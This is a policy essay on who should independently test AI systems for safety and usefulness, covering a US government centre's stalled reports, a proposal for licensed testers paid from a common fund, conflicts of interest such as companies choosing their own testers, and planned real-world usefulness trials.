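The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said instead that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". It remains unclear whether the White House can hold back a result.

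The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. By then the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters. But a lack of staff and money could also explain why the reports stopped. The centre has no permanent director, staff have left, and it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It still publishes some work, including the November draft of its guide to measuring uplift.

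Even without direct pressure, a government has an interest in the test's result, because it promotes AI, buys it and competes with other countries over it. So it matters which part of the government runs the test. Officials who buy assistants should want the truth before they pay for 500,000 licences, but an office whose job is to keep a national lead in AI seems a poor choice to run the test.

Fixed rules can limit the influence of these interests. ABC News makes a comparison with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside and publishes the data. The US government also wants its car industry to do well, but it would struggle to favour a manufacturer when every car takes the same test and the results are public. The National Hurricane Center's scoring works similarly. CAISI has more room to favour someone, because it chooses its benchmarks and doesn't publish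 every result.

### How licensed verification would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose conditions that would keep verification organisations independent of the companies they test. One of their examples is an AI tutor for schools, built on a frontier model. If the law required a test of such tutors, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. A licensing body approves testers for particular kinds of work. An organisation with a licence to assess classroom tutors could not use it to assess cybersecurity.
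2. The tutor's maker pays a compulsory fee into a common fund. Approved testers bid for the job, and the fund chooses one under published rules. The maker can object to a tester that has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it can't pick its own.
3. Before the test, the tester records a plan that names the question, the version of the tutor, the methods and the evidence it needs. If the maker refuses to hand something over, it has to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
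4. The fund pays the tester as it completes agreed stages, whatever the result.
5. The maker and the licensing body get the full report. Schools, teachers and parents get the findings they need to choose a tutor, without the maker's trade secrets, and the public gets a short statement of the result and its limits.

A tester could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding data. Each result would apply only to the version and use tested. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a school might often read a result for an AI tutor that had changed since the test.

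Kalkar and colleagues want the tests to cover effects on work and services, and who benefits and who bears the burdens. Their proposal therefore covers usefulness, which the laws so far do not. But it needs a licensing body, a fund and a supply of certified testers, and most of this doesn't exist yet. A government could spend years building this system for safety testing before anyone measured an AI tutor's effect on exam results. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and compulsory testing would create work for people in their field.

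### When the tested company picks the tester

Developers now choose most of their outside testers and often pay them, which is why the proposal includes a common fund. Credit ratings show how this arrangement can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages got top grades and later collapsed in value. The US government had officially recognized these agencies, but that wasn't enough to keep them strict.

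The crisis doesn't show how much of the error came from the way banks paid for ratings, since an agency could honestly have believed that house prices would hold up. But choosing the tester can distort results even if every tester is honest. Suppose a product doesn't deserve a certificate, and each tester has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If a fund assigns one tester, the product has a 20% chance of getting through. If the maker can hire up to three testers in turn and show customers only a pass, the chance rises to

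1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

provided that the testers make their mistakes independently. Testers may also notice that strict ones lose customers, and become more lenient.

A company's money compromises an evaluator's independence less when the company can't choose the evaluator. Drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews since 1992, but a company can't take a rejected drug to a rival American agency. The reviews still aren't fully independent, because they rely on trials that the companies sponsored.

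For office software, the Health Effects Institute may be a better model. It studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, and its research and review committees work independently of these sponsors and of each other. Sellers and large buyers of AI assistants could jointly pay for trials in the same way. Sellers would want the trials to find a large saving, but buyers would have little reason to exaggerate it because they have to negotiate a price.

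### Access is not enough

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to those of employees. Anthropic then made an agreement with Accenture, a consultancy that also works for governments. An evaluator with many clients depends less on any one of them, and what it learns at an AI company may help it test products for a public buyer. But a consultancy that also helps its clients adopt AI benefits if they believe AI is useful.

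Accountants face a similar conflict, and since 2002 US law has barred them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI testers. They also report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the new evaluators' independence.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem that even generous access may not produce useful results. An evaluator working at Anthropic's office might read the company's code and internal test results. To find out whether Claude saves caseworkers time, it would also need records of their work and a comparison group without Claude, neither of which it would find there. Information about what happens in use comes from the organisations that use AI, and often nobody collects it.

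An evaluator also needs control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators as those who use their own judgment and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides their computers, models and money. They must also be able to repeat their tests and keep evaluating over time. In a 2025 exercise by an international network of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any models, so Kenya may not have been able to repeat the test alone.

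Adan and colleagues also looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test without controlling the resources for it were at most partly independent. This is true in part by definition, because the definition of independence includes the ability to sustain the work.

By this standard, a government is better placed to test usefulness than safety. A benefits agency controls the offices, the staff and the case files, and needs only the product from the supplier. But it can lose that control if a contractor holds the data. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. The agency failed to provide complete data on time when the state's auditor general asked for it, which hampered later audits.

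Some outside reviews need less data because they rely more on interviews. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process called *assurance*, in which reviewers examine how an organisation built and uses a system as well as what the system produces. The reviewers question people from managers to users, and cover every stage from the system's intended value to its monitoring. The researchers tried the process on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance. A review like this could reveal early on that nobody had decided what a tool was for, but it can't show how much time the tool saves unless someone has already run a trial. "Third party" here means anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, so a colleague from another department might qualify.

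### FRAME's planned trials

The remit of the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, includes usefulness. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME's plan for panels of thousands of people, who will use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks. The panellists will report how they used the AI's answers, where they had to work around them and when they gave up. Software will log each session, and scripted chatbot runs will cover the same tasks without human users. The planned measures include rework, the burden of checking the AI's output and changes in decision speed.

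A transport company, for example, could learn which steps in rerouting vehicles and notifying customers can run on AI alone and which still need a dispatcher.

Comparing panellists with scripted runs can show how much of a model's ability is lost in use, but it doesn't measure uplift. Suppose the scripted runs complete 90% of the tasks and people with the AI complete 60%. If people without the AI would complete 40%, the AI helps them a lot, but if they would complete 70%, it hinders them. To measure uplift, FRAME would need a group without the AI, as Bean and colleagues had in their experiment with medical chatbots.

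Sponsors pay for FRAME's trials and can help design the tasks. Some headline figures will be public, and sponsors can get more detailed views. This could work well if the sponsors are buyers, since a transport company would want to know whether its dispatchers get faster. A developer that sponsored a trial could steer it towards tasks that suit its product. FRAME could guard against this by naming the sponsor of every trial and publishing the main result whoever paid. Schwartz and Waters also co-wrote the proposal for verification organisations. Under that proposal, a common fund would set aside grants for work like FRAME's on better testing methods.

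### Should governments test usefulness at all?

If a government saves money by leaving each buyer to run its own trial, most buyers will run none. A trial like the benefits agency's costs £250,000, and CAISSI's entire annual budget would pay for only about 30 of them. Suppose 200 town councils each consider paying £50,000 for the same assistant, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is useless. Each council's expected loss is £10,000, so none will pay for a trial, but their combined expected loss is £2 million. One public trial would be well worth its cost if it gave the right answer and the councils acted on it.

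Public tests can also come too late, as the Redbox evaluation did. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between two current models, but it matters less for findings that don't depend on the software version, such as LungIMPACT's.

Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them work for the developers or have contracts with them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Government salary limits make hiring harder. But a trial of letter writing needs different people. Economists and health researchers have run randomized trials for decades, so the staff shortage is probably less severe for testing usefulness than for testing safety.

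Political pressure is harder to deal with. A law can require a public tester to register every trial and publish the result by a fixed date, but a later government can repeal the law or cut the tester's budget. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the body that licenses testers could be private, like ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. A private body still needs income and may worry about offending its funders. Having several testers with different interests may be more practical. If a supplier, a public buyer and a trade union each ran a trial and found similar savings, it would matter less that none of them was neutral.

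The best argument against a government role is that customers can judge usefulness for themselves. An unsafe product can harm people who never chose it, but an assistant that saves no time mainly hurts the firm that pays for it. The firm can cancel its subscription, and it knows its own work better than a government tester does. An architect would learn very little from a public trial that used benefits letters. Governments can probably let buyers judge cheap tools that they choose and pay for themselves.

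The argument is weaker when users can't tell whether a product helps, as METR's programmers couldn't. A company that renewed its licences because of such impressions could be wasting money. Markets also work badly when one person pays for a product, another uses it and a third lives with the result. Many healthcare organisations kept Epic's old sepsis model for years after a better one came out, and their patients could hardly object. A person who gets a confusing letter about benefits can't take the claim to another agency, the way clients might leave an architect whose assistant writes confusing letters.
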